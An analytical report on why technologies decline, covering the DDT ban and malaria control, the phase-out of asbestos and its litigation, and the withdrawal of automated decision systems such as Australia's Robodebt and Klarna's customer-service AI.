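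The strongest evidence of harm came from birds. Researchers compared eggs in museums with eggs from the wild and found that the shells of some species had become thinner after DDT came into use. Thin shells break before the chicks hatch. Laboratory birds fed DDE, which forms when DDT breaks down, also laid eggs with thin shells. Defenders of DDT objected that the laboratory doses were unrealistically high and that wild birds were exposed to many other pollutants. Neither kind of evidence was enough alone, but together they made a good case, because the egg comparisons showed that shells had thinned in the wild and the feeding trials showed that DDE could cause thinning.

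Later evidence strengthened the link between DDT and thin eggshells. By 1975 researchers had found that DDE, a breakdown product of DDT, blocks an enzyme that moves calcium into the shell, and no other chemical they had tested thinned shells as much. As DDT residues declined, shells began to thicken again. On Long Island, the number of young ospreys that survived to leave the nest rose from four a year to 26.

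The evidence of harm to people was much weaker. DDT caused liver tumours in mice, but studies of people who had worked with it were too small and short to show whether it caused cancer in humans. The Surgeon General testified that he had no basis for calling it a carcinogen.

The EPA took over pesticide regulation from the Department of Agriculture in December 1970. The Environmental Defense Fund had sued to force action on DDT, and in January 1971 the EPA, under a court order, gave notice that it would cancel every remaining approval of the pesticide. Thirty-one companies that made DDT products demanded a hearing, which ran from August 1971 to March 1972 and took testimony from 125 expert witnesses. The hearing examiner recommended keeping all the uses the Department of Agriculture considered essential.

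William Ruckelshaus, the EPA's administrator, overruled the hearing examiner on 14 June 1972. The law required Ruckelshaus to weigh the risks of DDT against its benefits, and he concluded that cotton growers could get satisfactory yields at an acceptable cost with other insecticides. He accepted that organophosphates are more dangerous to the people who handle them, so he delayed the ban until the end of the year while the government taught farmers to use them safely. In December 1973 a federal appeals court upheld his decision.

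The order did not cover public health, quarantine or export uses. Environmental Law Reporter's *Cancellation of Last Agricultural Registrations for DDT Use* (1973) records that the EPA cancelled the last approvals for using DDT on farms on 16 April 1973 and refused to allow it on stored sweet potatoes. Eleven days later the agency gave Washington and Idaho temporary permission to use DDT against the pea leaf weevil, and in 1974 it let the Forest Service spray against an outbreak of tussock moths. In 1975 it refused Louisiana's request to use 2.25 million pounds of DDT on cotton.

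### How much of the fall the ban caused

DDT use had already fallen from 79 million to 40 million pounds a year by 1967. The Department of Agriculture did not begin cancelling approvals until that November, starting with uses against house flies and roaches and on the leaves of some crops. Insect resistance and better insecticides must therefore explain much of the early decline. Public concern after *Silent Spring* may have contributed, but use had begun to fall three years before the book appeared.

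From 1967 to 1972, DDT use fell by another 18 million to 28 million pounds, depending on which estimate for the early 1970s is right. The causes of this decline are harder to separate, because resistance was still spreading while regulators were narrowing the permitted uses and eight states had outlawed DDT except in emergencies. The 1972 order could end only the remaining 12 million to 22 million pounds, or 15 to 28 percent of the peak.

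The ban did, however, end farm use much sooner than the existing decline would have. DDT use on cotton had been falling by about 8 percent a year, and at that rate farmers would still have been spraying about 6 million pounds in 1980. The request from Louisiana suggests that some growers would also have gone back to DDT when other insecticides failed.

The EPA estimated that losing DDT cost cotton growers $7.75 million a year, or about two cents for each American. Growers in the South Atlantic states bore about $6 million of this, or some $630 for each farm that had used DDT. The EPA assumed that these farmers would otherwise have kept using DDT as often as before, so its estimate is probably too high. But it also left out any loss of yield, and cotton specialists in two Mississippi Delta states thought that DDT would have raised yields, by as much as 14 percent in places.

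### South Africa's switch to pyrethroids and back

Unlike farmers, malaria programmes spray DDT on the inside walls of houses, where mosquitoes rest after biting, so the chemical mostly stays indoors. South Africa began doing this in 1946 and covered all its malarial areas by 1958. *Anopheles funestus*, a mosquito that bites mainly people and rests indoors, disappeared from the country in the 1950s, according to *Pyrethroid resistance in southern African Anopheles funestus extends to Likoma Island*.

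In 1996 the provinces of KwaZulu-Natal and Mpumalanga replaced DDT with pyrethroids, synthetic versions of an insecticide found in chrysanthemums. *Malaria control in South Africa 2000–2010* (Moonasar, Nuthulaganti and colleagues, 2012) says they switched because communities disliked DDT. Pyrethroids seemed to work equally well at the time. Then the mosquito *A. funestus* returned to northern KwaZulu-Natal, next to Mozambique, and researchers found in 1999 that it could survive pyrethroids. DDT still killed every mosquito they tested.

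KwaZulu-Natal had about 600 malaria cases in 1991–92 and 41,786 in 2000, when 340 people died. The province went back to DDT that March, and cases fell to 9,473 in 2001 and 380 in 2010. Giving up DDT may have caused the epidemic, and bringing it back may have ended it, but other things changed as well.

The usual malaria drug, sulfadoxine-pyrimethamine, cured only 11 of 98 patients in a trial in 2000, according to *Effect of Artemether-Lumefantrine Policy and Improved Vector Control on Malaria Burden* (Barnes, Durrheim and colleagues, 2005). More than half the patients tested afterwards carried the form of the parasite that infects mosquitoes, so they could pass the disease on. In January 2001 the province introduced a new drug combination, artemether-lumefantrine, which cured 97 of 98 patients and left only 2 percent carrying that form. Infected people and mosquitoes could cross the border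 from southern Mozambique, which had begun spraying houses in October 2000.

Duffy and Mutabingwa (2005), in *Rolling Back a Malaria Epidemic in South Africa*, point out that cases began to fall after DDT was brought back but before the new drug was introduced. This is evidence for DDT, but malaria in KwaZulu-Natal peaks between January and May, so cases would have fallen in the middle of 2000 anyway. By the next peak, early in 2001, all three measures were in place, so the province never went through a whole peak season with DDT as the only change.

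Results from Thailand give a rough idea of how much each measure contributed. On the country's north-western border, a similar drug combination cut cases of the deadliest kind of malaria by 47 percent in a year, with no change in mosquito control. If the new drug did the same in KwaZulu-Natal, it would have reduced 41,786 cases to about 22,000. Spraying would then have had to cut those by a further 57 percent to reach the 9,473 cases recorded in 2001. The new drug may have contributed more than this estimate suggests, because the drug it replaced had almost stopped working. Barnes and colleagues think that neither measure would have done as well alone and that nobody can accurately say how much each contributed.

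The other malarial provinces do not settle the question either:

| Province | Cases in 2000 | Cases in 2010 | Fall | New drug combination from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KwaZulu-Natal | 41,786 | 380 | 99% | 2001 |
| Mpumalanga | 12,390 | 2,187 | 82% | 2001 |
| Limpopo | 9,487 | 4,174 | 56% | 2004 |

Limpopo had the smallest fall in malaria, and Moonasar and colleagues do not list it among the provinces that gave up DDT. This is what one would expect if returning to DDT helped the others. But Limpopo was also the last to change its malaria drug, and it kept receiving infected travellers from Zimbabwe and Mozambique. In Mpumalanga, heavy flooding contributed to the epidemic of 2000, according to *Changes in malaria morbidity and mortality in Mpumalanga Province, South Africa*.

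The cause of the rise is uncertain too. Barnes and colleagues date its start to 1995, the year before the switch to pyrethroids, and resistance to the old drug was already growing in the mid-1990s. Giving up DDT probably made the epidemic much worse by letting an efficient carrier of malaria re-establish itself, but it was unlikely to be the only cause.

Even after 2000, KwaZulu-Natal used DDT only on traditional houses of mud, reed or wood. At least 40 percent of homesteads in the area that Barnes and colleagues studied had painted or plastered walls. DDT leaves an unsightly residue on these walls, so workers continued to spray them with pyrethroids.

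Mozambique similarly replaced DDT with a pyrethroid in 1993, abandoned the pyrethroid in 2000 because of resistance, and brought back DDT in 2005, according to Casimiro, Hemingway and colleagues (2007) in *Monitoring the operational impact of insecticide usage for malaria control*. Planners chose DDT after testing which insecticides still killed the local mosquitoes and comparing the costs. Resistance to DDT had helped drive American cotton growers away from it, and mosquitoes can become resistant to it as well, so the return to DDT by malaria programmes in southern Africa may not be permanent.

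### What the treaty and the World Health Organization allow

The Stockholm Convention, an international treaty on chemicals that persist in the environment, came into force in 2004. It requires governments to eliminate most of the substances on its original list, but only to restrict DDT. A country may make or use DDT to control disease carriers if it follows the advice of the World Health Organization (WHO) and has no safe, effective and affordable local alternative. It must notify the treaty's secretariat, which keeps a public register, and report every three years on how much it uses. The member countries regularly review whether anyone still needs DDT, with the stated aim of eventually ending its use.

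The WHO's position on DDT has shifted several times. It launched a campaign to eradicate malaria in 1955 that relied heavily on spraying houses with DDT, and gave up the goal of worldwide eradication in 1969. In 2006 it again promoted indoor spraying, including with DDT, where malaria is widespread. In 2009 it joined the United Nations Environment Programme in a plan to phase out DDT by the early 2020s. In 2011 it said countries still needed DDT until they had good enough substitutes, and its more recent guidelines allow DDT only where no alternative works as well.

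Worldwide use of DDT for disease control fell from about 5,400 tonnes in 2001 to about 3,800 in 2014, roughly a tenth of what Americans alone used in 1959. India was by far the largest user and is the only country known to still make DDT. Several African countries, including South Africa, have also used it under the treaty.

### Did the ban cost millions of lives?

The novelist Michael Crichton said in a 2003 speech that the DDT ban had killed tens of millions of poor people, most of them children. Other critics of Rachel Carson have made similar claims. Malaria kills so many people that the total could be large. It killed about 781,000 in 2009, so if spraying could have prevented a tenth of that number every year, going without it for 30 years would have led to more than 2 million deaths. The dispute is over whether the American ban stopped the spraying.

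The 1972 US order against DDT did not legally stop any malaria spraying, because it exempted exports and public health. American exports had already halved between 1970 and 1972, before the order took effect. The WHO had given up on eradication three years before the order, and its campaign had never covered most of tropical Africa, where malaria kills the most people. Sri Lanka, which critics of the order often cite, cut its cases to fewer than 20 in 1963, stopped routine spraying, and had about half a million cases by the end of the decade. It went back to DDT, but had to change insecticides in the 1970s because its mosquitoes had become resistant.

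The American ban damaged DDT's reputation well beyond American farms, and this plausibly led to some deaths. Critics argue that aid agencies became reluctant to pay for DDT even where it was legal and would have saved lives. South Africa shows that dislike of DDT could be deadly even without a ban. But malaria killed 453 people in the whole country in 2000, and some of them would have died even if every province had kept DDT. For the toll of the American ban to reach millions, many poorer countries would have had to give up effective spraying because of it, and the order of events in Sri Lanka and at the WHO is evidence against that. Ending farm use may also have saved some lives, because spraying fields exposes mosquitoes to the same insecticide and speeds up resistance.

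## Asbestos: abandoned in some countries, still used in others

American companies gave up almost all use of asbestos while most of its uses were still legal. Asbestos is the name for six fire-resistant minerals that split into fine, strong fibres. Builders put the fibres into insulation, cement pipe and roofing, and carmakers put them into brakes. American industry used 803,000 tonnes in 1973 and an estimated 50 tonnes in 2025, according to *Asbestos*, a US Geological Survey summary (Flanagan, 2026). A broad federal ban has been in force only since 2024. Other countries still mine about a million tonnes a year or more.

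### Why the harm took decades to show

Breathing in asbestos fibres can scar the lungs, which is called asbestosis, and can cause lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen that is very rare in people who have had no contact with asbestos. *The characteristics of asbestos-related disease claims*, a study of South Korean workers who won compensation, found that mesothelioma developed an average of 34 years after first exposure, and lung cancer 33 years after.

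A study of workers new to the job could make asbestos work look safer than it was. *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States* describes a Second World War survey of four naval shipyards that found three cases of asbestosis among the men who insulated pipes. The researchers concluded that the job was safe at low dust levels, but most of the men had done it for less than five years.

The first evidence linking asbestos to lung cancer came from autopsies. *Pott and the prospects for prevention*, a 1975 lecture, recounts that a single American case attracted little notice in 1935. In 1949 the British researcher Merewether reported lung cancer in 31 of 235 autopsies on people with asbestosis (13 percent), against 91 of 6,884 on people with silicosis (1.3 percent). Silicosis is also lung scarring caused by dust, so the comparison pointed to asbestos in particular.

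Autopsies of workers who had fallen ill could not show how many others stayed well, so the epidemiologist Richard Doll followed 113 men who had worked with asbestos for at least 20 years. He published the results in 1955. According to *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer*, 39 of the men died, compared with 15.4 expected from national death rates, and 11 died of lung cancer, compared with 0.8 expected. German doctors had reported a link between asbestos and lung cancer in 1938, and Germany had begun compensating victims in 1943.

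The largest of these studies followed 17,800 American and Canadian insulation workers from 1967 to 1979. *Mesothelioma mortality in asbestos workers* reports about four times the expected lung cancer and 236 mesotheliomas up to the age of 80. The mesothelioma deaths roughly fit the rule

death rate = b × tᵏ,

where t is the number of years since first exposure, b depends on how heavy the exposure was, and k is between 3 and 4. With k at 3, the yearly risk is eight times as high after 40 years as after 20, and 512 times as high as after five. By the time a workforce began to die in noticeable numbers, its employer had usually been using asbestos for a generation.

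### The American decline

American consumption fell to about 360,000 tonnes in 1980 and about 55,000 in 1989, when the EPA issued its first general ban. More than nine-tenths of the decline came before that ban. The decline sped up from about 11 percent a year in the 1970s to about 19 percent a year in the 1980s. Flanagan attributes it to "health and liability issues", which led users to switch to other materials, but does not separate their effects.

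The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) set its first workplace limit on asbestos in 1971, at 12 fibres per cubic centimetre of air, and had lowered it to 0.2 by the late 1980s. The EPA also banned most sprayed asbestos fireproofing in 1973. These rules made asbestos more expensive to handle but left most products legal, so the users with the best alternatives would give it up first.

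Many users had alternatives, such as glass fibre for insulation and plastic for pipe. By 1991 nearly all new American vehicles had disc brakes without asbestos, although no rule required it. Chlorine makers, however, still use asbestos in diaphragms that separate chlorine from caustic soda, and they have been the only American users of raw asbestos since at least 2015. Switching usually means replacing expensive cells, so the money already spent on equipment encouraged owners to continue. The plants also employ few people who might later sue.

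### Lawsuits and insurance

Lawsuits became a serious threat in 1973, the year American use peaked. In *Borel v. Fibreboard*, an insulation worker's case, a federal appeals court held manufacturers liable for failing to warn workers of the danger. *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026), a post by a lawyer who represents injured workers, dates modern asbestos litigation from that ruling.

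About 21,000 people had filed asbestos claims by 1982. On 26 August that year Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos company, filed for bankruptcy although it was still solvent. It faced about 16,500 lawsuits and estimated that the total would reach some 50,000 and cost roughly $2 billion, nearly twice its net worth. Bankruptcy halted the suits while the company negotiated a trust to pay victims. The trust opened in 1988 and soon ran short of money. Meanwhile, lawyers looked for other companies to sue. The research institute RAND later estimated that by the end of 2002 about 730,000 people had filed claims against at least 8,400 companies, at a cost of some $70 billion to the companies and their insurers.

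Those claims arose from past sales, so a company could not cancel them by leaving the business. Claims from new sales would come decades later, so a company could cover them with a small sum now. If a tonne sold today will lead to $1,000 of claims in 34 years, a firm that earns 10 percent interest can cover them by setting aside $39. Lawsuits should therefore have done little to discourage further sales by a firm that considered only money.

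Insurers made future lawsuits an immediate concern for companies that used asbestos. Many companies had bought policies that covered any injury during the policy year, however late the victim sued. In 1981 a federal appeals court ruled that every insurer whose policy was in force between a victim's first exposure and diagnosis could have to pay. By the mid-1980s insurers were routinely excluding asbestos from new liability policies. Companies that kept using it then had to bear the risk alone, and the Manville case had shown how large that risk could be. Buyers could also be sued, so a builder or carmaker had reason to switch even if a substitute cost a little more.

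Asbestos use had already fallen by more than half by 1980, when lawsuits were still few, and the mid-1970s recession and new dust limits probably explain more of that decline than lawsuits do. Fear of liability better fits the faster fall of the 1980s, although limits also tightened and substitutes improved in those years. The best evidence that this fear had a lasting effect is that use kept falling after a court removed most of the federal ban in 1991.

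### How the 1989 ban failed

The EPA began work on a ban in 1979 under the Toxic Substances Control Act and reviewed more than a hundred studies. The final rule would have ended almost all uses in three stages by 1997. The agency estimated that it would prevent 202 deaths, or 148 if later deaths counted for less than earlier ones, and cost $450 million to $800 million.

Manufacturers challenged the rule in the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, which struck it down in October 1991. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (Smith, 1991), the court accepted that asbestos was dangerous. By law, however, the EPA had to use the "least burdensome" requirements that would give adequate protection. The court's main objection was that the agency had compared a full ban with doing nothing more, without calculating what warning labels or stricter workplace controls would achieve.

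Smith also objected to the price of some of the bans:

| Product | Deaths prevented over 13 years | Cost ($ million) | Cost per death prevented ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shingles | 0.32 | 23–34 | 72–106 |
| Cement pipe | 3 | 128–227 | 43–76 |
| Coatings | 3.33 | 46–181 | 14–54 |
| Paper products | 0.60 | 4–5 | 7–8 |
| Gaskets | 32 | 207–263 | 6–8 |

These products account for most of the cost but fewer than 40 of the deaths. Subtracting them leaves roughly $40 million to $90 million for everything else, chiefly brakes, which accounted for more than 100 deaths. Banning asbestos brakes therefore cost less than $1 million for each death prevented. The court was tempted to uphold the brake ban, but the EPA had not examined evidence that substitute brakes might cause more road deaths in older cars designed for asbestos. It also had not properly weighed the cancer risk from making plastic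 and iron pipe.

The long delay before illness made the ban's benefits hard to count. The EPA quantified benefits only for the 13 years to 2000, which made the ban look worse than it was. But the agency also discounted deaths from the date of exposure instead of the date of illness, which made the ban look better. If it had discounted from the date of illness at its rate of 3 percent a year, a death 34 years after exposure would have counted for only about 37 percent as much.

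According to EPA's *Asbestos Ban and Phase Out*, the ruling left the ban in place for flooring felt, rollboard, some kinds of paper and any new use, but companies could go on selling the products they were still making in 1989. The EPA did not complete another ban on an existing chemical under the same part of the law until after Congress rewrote it in 2016. It proposed banning lead fishing sinkers in 1994 but never finalized the ban. Donald Elliott, a former EPA general counsel, called the failure to regulate asbestos a "disaster" and blamed the court's conservative reading of the law, according to the Science History Institute's summary of an interview with him.

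Until 2019, American companies could legally have brought back many of the asbestos products they had abandoned, as the EPA acknowledged when it closed the gap that year. They did not do so on any scale, and American asbestos consumption had fallen to 500 tonnes or less by 2018. Leaded gasoline, by contrast, was back on sale within a year of its suspension in 1925. Refiners at the time did not face insurers who refused to cover them or lawsuits from large numbers of motorists.

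### The 2024 rule and its survival

The 2016 law removed the "least burdensome" test. In March 2024 the EPA used its new powers to ban the remaining uses of chrysotile, or white asbestos, the only kind still in commercial use. The rule, EPA's *Asbestos Part 1; Chrysotile Asbestos* (2024), ended imports of the raw fibre that May. Most chlorine plants that use asbestos must stop using it by 2029, and the rest by 2036. The last permitted gaskets, used in handling nuclear waste, are banned after 2037.

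Flanagan's estimate of 50 tonnes for 2025 is a five-year average of imports, because nobody publishes the size of the plants' stocks. Importers brought in 41 tonnes in 2021, 224 in 2022 and none since. The estimate will therefore reach zero in 2027 even if the plants are still using up their stocks.

The Trump administration at first moved to reopen the rule. In February 2025 the Fifth Circuit paused the lawsuits against the rule at the EPA's request, and in June the agency said it would reconsider parts of the rule, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Backs Off Plan to Revamp Chrysotile Asbestos Phase Out Rule* (2025) reports that the reconsideration could have taken two and a half years. On 7 July the EPA dropped the plan and said it would consider issuing guidance instead. Its lawyers defended the rule at the hearing on 1 June 2026 (Borst, *EPA defends Biden-era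 asbestos ban in court*, 2026).

On 19 November 2026 the court dismissed every challenge without deciding whether the rule was lawful. Engelhardt (2026), in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, found that no challenger had shown in time that the rule injured it or its members. The chemical industry's associations had addressed this in two sentences of their opening brief. Unions and health groups, which wanted a stricter rule, also failed to show injury in time.

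The rule therefore stands, but on narrow grounds. Two months earlier, another panel of the same court had struck down a similar EPA rule on the solvent methylene chloride. National Law Review's *What's Next for the Future of TSCA* calls that decision the first federal ruling on the substance of the 2016 changes. The asbestos rule might not have survived the same scrutiny. It also does not cover asbestos already in American buildings.

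### Europe's bans and the argument for controlled use

European governments relied more on bans. The Nordic countries led in the 1980s, and Italy, Germany and France followed in the 1990s. The European Union banned the remaining uses of chrysotile from 2005, but let existing chlorine plants keep using asbestos diaphragms for another twenty years.

Canada, then a major exporter, challenged the French ban at the World Trade Organization (WTO), arguing that France could protect workers by controlling the dust. In March 2001 the WTO's appeal judges upheld the ban. They held that a country may choose how much protection it wants, and that controlled use could not achieve France's aim of stopping the spread of the disease. Ten years earlier, the Fifth Circuit had decided much the same question the other way, because American law at the time ruled out aiming for zero risk if a less burdensome measure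 was adequate.

Producers still defend controlled use, arguing that chrysotile is less dangerous than the blue and brown kinds that used to be common, that cement locks the fibres in, and that factories can keep dust very low. The first claim is largely right for mesothelioma, but all kinds of asbestos cause cancer, and *Global use of asbestos* reports that researchers have found disease in every exposed group they have studied, including workers' families. Dust controls in factories also do not protect a roofer who saws a cement sheet or a householder who breaks one up thirty years later.

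The International Labour Organization adopted a convention on asbestos in 1986 as a compromise between supporters and opponents of its use. According to *Global Asbestos Disaster*, producers later took the phrase "safe use" out of context.

### Who still mines and uses it

Four countries mine nearly all the world's asbestos. The USGS (2025) and Flanagan give very different figures for Russia in 2024:

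| Country | 2024, first estimate (tonnes) | 2024, revised (tonnes) | 2025, estimate (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 600,000 | 306,900 | 310,000 |
| Kazakhstan | 210,000 | 225,700 | 250,000 |
| China | 200,000 | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| Brazil | 160,000 | 166,890 | 150,000 |
| World | 1,200,000 | 949,000 | 960,000 |

The reported drop in Russian production is probably an error. Kazan-Allen (2026), in *A Peek behind Russia’s Asbestos Curtain*, quotes an unnamed source who said that newer data show Russia producing at its usual level. She campaigns against asbestos, so she would have welcomed a fall. If Russia mined 600,000 to 715,000 tonnes in 2025, the world total was about 1.25 million to 1.37 million tonnes.

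World asbestos production peaked at nearly 5 million tonnes a year in the late 1970s. Demand was stable at 1.1 million to 1.4 million tonnes a year from 2015 to 2024, so other countries did not take up most of the asbestos that rich countries gave up. Much of the current demand is for cheap roofing and pipe in Asia. India mines almost no asbestos but imports several hundred thousand tonnes a year, mainly for cement roofing sheets.

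Some mines kept producing asbestos after their owners sold them or a court ruled against mining it. Manville sold its Canadian mine to a local group in 1983, and the mine continued exporting for almost three decades. Brazil's Supreme Federal Court declared the mining, sale and use of asbestos unconstitutional in 2017 and confirmed this in 2023, but a mine in the state of Goiás still produces it. The state has set a five-year deadline, but it starts only when the state and the company agree on a closure plan, which they had not done by September 2025. All the raw asbestos that the United States imported from 2021 to 2024 came from Brazil.

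Governments of asbestos-mining countries have also resisted international controls. The Rotterdam Convention requires exporters of listed hazardous substances to obtain the importing country's consent, but members must agree unanimously to add a substance to the list. Canada helped block the listing of chrysotile until its last mines closed, and Russia, Kazakhstan and a few other countries have continued to block it.

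Asbestos exporters have not faced the same liability abroad. A roofer in India can rarely sue a Russian mine, and few victims in poorer countries get a diagnosis. Companies can also withdraw a product from one market while still selling it in others. Rothschild's *Unreasonable Risk* (2023) opens with Johnson & Johnson's baby powder, a talc product in which American government tests found asbestos in 2019. The company denied that its powder contained asbestos but faced thousands of lawsuits. In 2020 it announced that it would stop selling talc-based powder in the United States and Canada, but it kept selling the powder in other countries until 2023.

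## AI and automated decision systems withdrawn by firms and public bodies

Organisations can be slow to withdraw software that decides who gets a benefit or answers a customer's question, even after it has visibly failed. They could switch it off in a day, and they have no reactor or aircraft to write off. The Australian government ran Robodebt, an automated scheme for reclaiming welfare payments, for almost three years after newspapers reported that it was billing people for money they did not owe.

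### Robodebt, 2015–2019

For years, Australia's Department of Human Services had compared the income that benefit recipients declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. Each year officers picked about 20,000 of the most likely overpayments, checked the files, contacted the people and, if necessary, asked employers for details. In May 2015 the government adopted a plan to pursue 866,857 discrepancies from three past financial years with as little staff involvement as possible. The plan was part of a package of measures that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, later investigated the scheme, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview.

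The new system took the income an employer had reported, often for a whole year, and divided it evenly among the fortnights, but by law a benefit depended on what the person earned in each fortnight. If someone was out of work for 13 fortnights and then earned $2,000 in each of the other 13, the average would be $1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit fell by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100, the system would calculate an overpayment of $450 for each fortnight out of work, or $5,850 in all, though the person owed nothing. Averaging gives the right answer only for people whose pay never varies, and many people claim benefits because their pay varies.

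The scheme also removed the steps at which an officer might have noticed the mistake. Recipients now had to disprove the debt with payslips up to five years old, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. The department left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. In the 2015 pilots only about 40 percent of people made contact, and the system averaged the income of those who did not. It also averaged the income of people who logged on and confirmed their yearly total, without warning them of the consequences. By 27 January 2017 the department had raised debts based on averaged income, plus a 10 percent penalty, against 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those who had been through the online system.

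The full system started in September 2016 and soon sent 20,000 notices a week. Officers had previously reviewed that many cases in a year. Warnings had begun two years before the full system started.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Government lawyers said averaging might conflict with the law | The cabinet proposal left out averaging and said no new law was needed |
| December 2016 to January 2017 | The press reported false debts and a suicide | Ministers defended the scheme and attacked its critics |
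| By mid-2018 | Tribunal members set aside debts based only on averaging | The department corrected those cases and continued averaging |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm's draft advice said averaging was not permissible | The department never had the advice finalised |
| March 2019 | Government solicitors said averaging could not prove a debt in a case before the Federal Court | The department recalculated that debt as zero, hoping to end the case |
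| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General gave similar advice | The government settled a second case and stopped averaging |

The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, could have stopped the scheme sooner. Officials gave him a misleading account of the 2014 advice, and in April 2017 he reported that the system calculated debts accurately. Ministers then cited his report against their critics for two years.

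On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts on averaged income alone. The decision was formally its own, but in practice it was forced, because the settlement of the second case included a court declaration that averaging could not establish a debt. By then the department had hired large numbers of temporary staff to handle enquiries, and it was clear that Robodebt would never deliver the expected savings. But the people it billed had borne most of the harm from its errors, and the government did not take that harm into account until the courts made it do so.

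The Australian government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled A$1.751 billion in debts. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that a judge approved a further A$475 million for about 125,000 claimants, an average of A$3,800 each. It puts Robodebt's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

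### Collections of cancelled systems

Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, asked experts and searched news reports and official documents for automated decision systems that public bodies in Australia, New Zealand, Europe and North America had paused or cancelled. Their search ran until September 2020, before generative AI came into wide use. They found 61 cases, in which 31 systems had been in use, nine had reached a pilot and three were still under development. The other 18 were bans or moratoriums, mostly on police use of face recognition. The researchers treated these as pre-emptive, although some of the police forces may already have tried the technology.

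| Factor in the decision | Cases (of 61) |
|---|---|
| The public body's doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society groups | 26 |
| Critical press investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Official concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical review by a government body | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
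| Supplier withdrew the system | 3 |
| Other | 5 |

The factors add up to 147, or about 2.4 for each system, so officials seldom acted for a single reason. Nine of the 19 "legal action" cases were bans passed by city councils, not lawsuits. The researchers found many of their cases through press reports, so the press probably looks more influential than it was, and a department that quietly let a useless program lapse would rarely appear.

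The 61 cases also cannot give a rate of abandonment, because nobody knows how many systems governments were running. That is still hard to find out. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* describes a review by Australia's information commissioner of 23 federal agencies that the law allows to automate decisions. Only four disclosed that they did so, and ten did not mention the subject.

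*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) compares 40 campaigns against systems that critics considered harmful, 24 of which had led to abandonment. It describes a common sequence in which people discover the system or its harm, gather evidence, publicise it and confront the owner, who decides whether to repair or abandon the system and then deals with the aftermath. The stages can repeat or overlap.

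Some owners withdrew a system within days, while cases that went through the courts took years. Oregon stopped a four-year trial of software that screened child abuse reports two weeks after a news agency's story about the software. In Idaho, lawyers challenging a program that allocated home care spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts.

Two of the patterns that Johnson and colleagues found help explain Robodebt. Owners abandoned consumer products faster than systems that officials used to make decisions about other people, who often did not know the software existed. Owners also withdrew chatbots more easily than software that an office had come to depend on. When a court ruled against Arkansas's system for allocating home care, officials had to rush to train people to do the assessments again. If an organisation has dismissed its assessors, withdrawing the software has a cost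 that its price does not include.

The 24 abandonments out of 40 do not show how often campaigns succeed, because the researchers chose cases with plenty of public documents. They also left out systems dropped only because of cost or because the owners had found something better, which are probably the most common reasons in business.

### Projects that firms drop before using them

S&P Global (2025) surveyed 1,006 managers and professionals in North America and Europe. The share of companies that abandoned most of their AI projects before putting them into production rose from 17 to 42 percent in a year, and the average company scrapped 46 percent of its projects between the first trial and broad adoption. These figures measure failed trials, and few of these firms had discontinued a technology already in use. In the same survey, the share of organisations investing in AI that used generative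 AI, which produces text, images or code, across the whole organisation rose from 13 to 27 percent.

Both figures can rise together because firms try more projects. A firm that tests four projects and drops one has three in use. If it tests 20 more the next year and drops 11, it has abandoned most of that year's projects but has 12 in use.

Fortune (2025) reported a finding from MIT's NANDA initiative that only about 5 percent of generative AI pilots brought rapid revenue growth. The other 95 percent did not necessarily fail, though they are often counted as failures, because a company may keep a tool that saves staff an hour a week without any visible effect on its accounts. The estimate rested on 150 interviews, a survey of 350 employees and 300 publicly known deployments, which is weak evidence for a rate covering all companies.

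The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of firms whether they have recently used AI in any part of the business. In *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reports that the share that said yes rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. As with the online banking figures, this net rise does not show how many firms stopped using AI.

*The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) reports that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Agents are programs that carry out tasks of several steps with little supervision. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. Companies may be persisting with agents because they expect the benefit to come later, or because they see competitors doing the same, as in the cascades described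 earlier. The survey results do not distinguish between these explanations, and a company expanding agents in one department may be withdrawing them from another.

### Klarna and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, reversed a staffing decision more than its adoption of AI in customer service. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of customer service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person.

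Klarna kept its assistant, however. In its results for the third quarter of 2025, the company said that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, about a fifth more than at the start, and had saved $60 million. These are Klarna's own measurements, and the number of agents depends on what it assumes a person would have done with the same chats. But even if the figures are heavily discounted, Klarna did not discontinue the assistant, which was handling more work after the supposed retreat.

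The Commonwealth Bank of Australia said in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. In August the bank conceded that it had not properly considered everything relevant and that the jobs were not redundant. It apologised and let the staff keep their jobs, but did not announce that it was withdrawing the bot.

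In both cases the reversal was easy because the company could add people without removing the software. A customer service department can divide work between people and software in any proportion, and can later shift it back without an announcement.

### Watching an algorithm make mistakes

Managers and customers may also abandon software because they judge its errors more harshly than a person's. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested this in five experiments reported in *Algorithm Aversion*. Participants chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, which might be their own. In one task they used business school students' applications to predict how well the students had done. Some participants first saw the model's forecasts and how far off they were.

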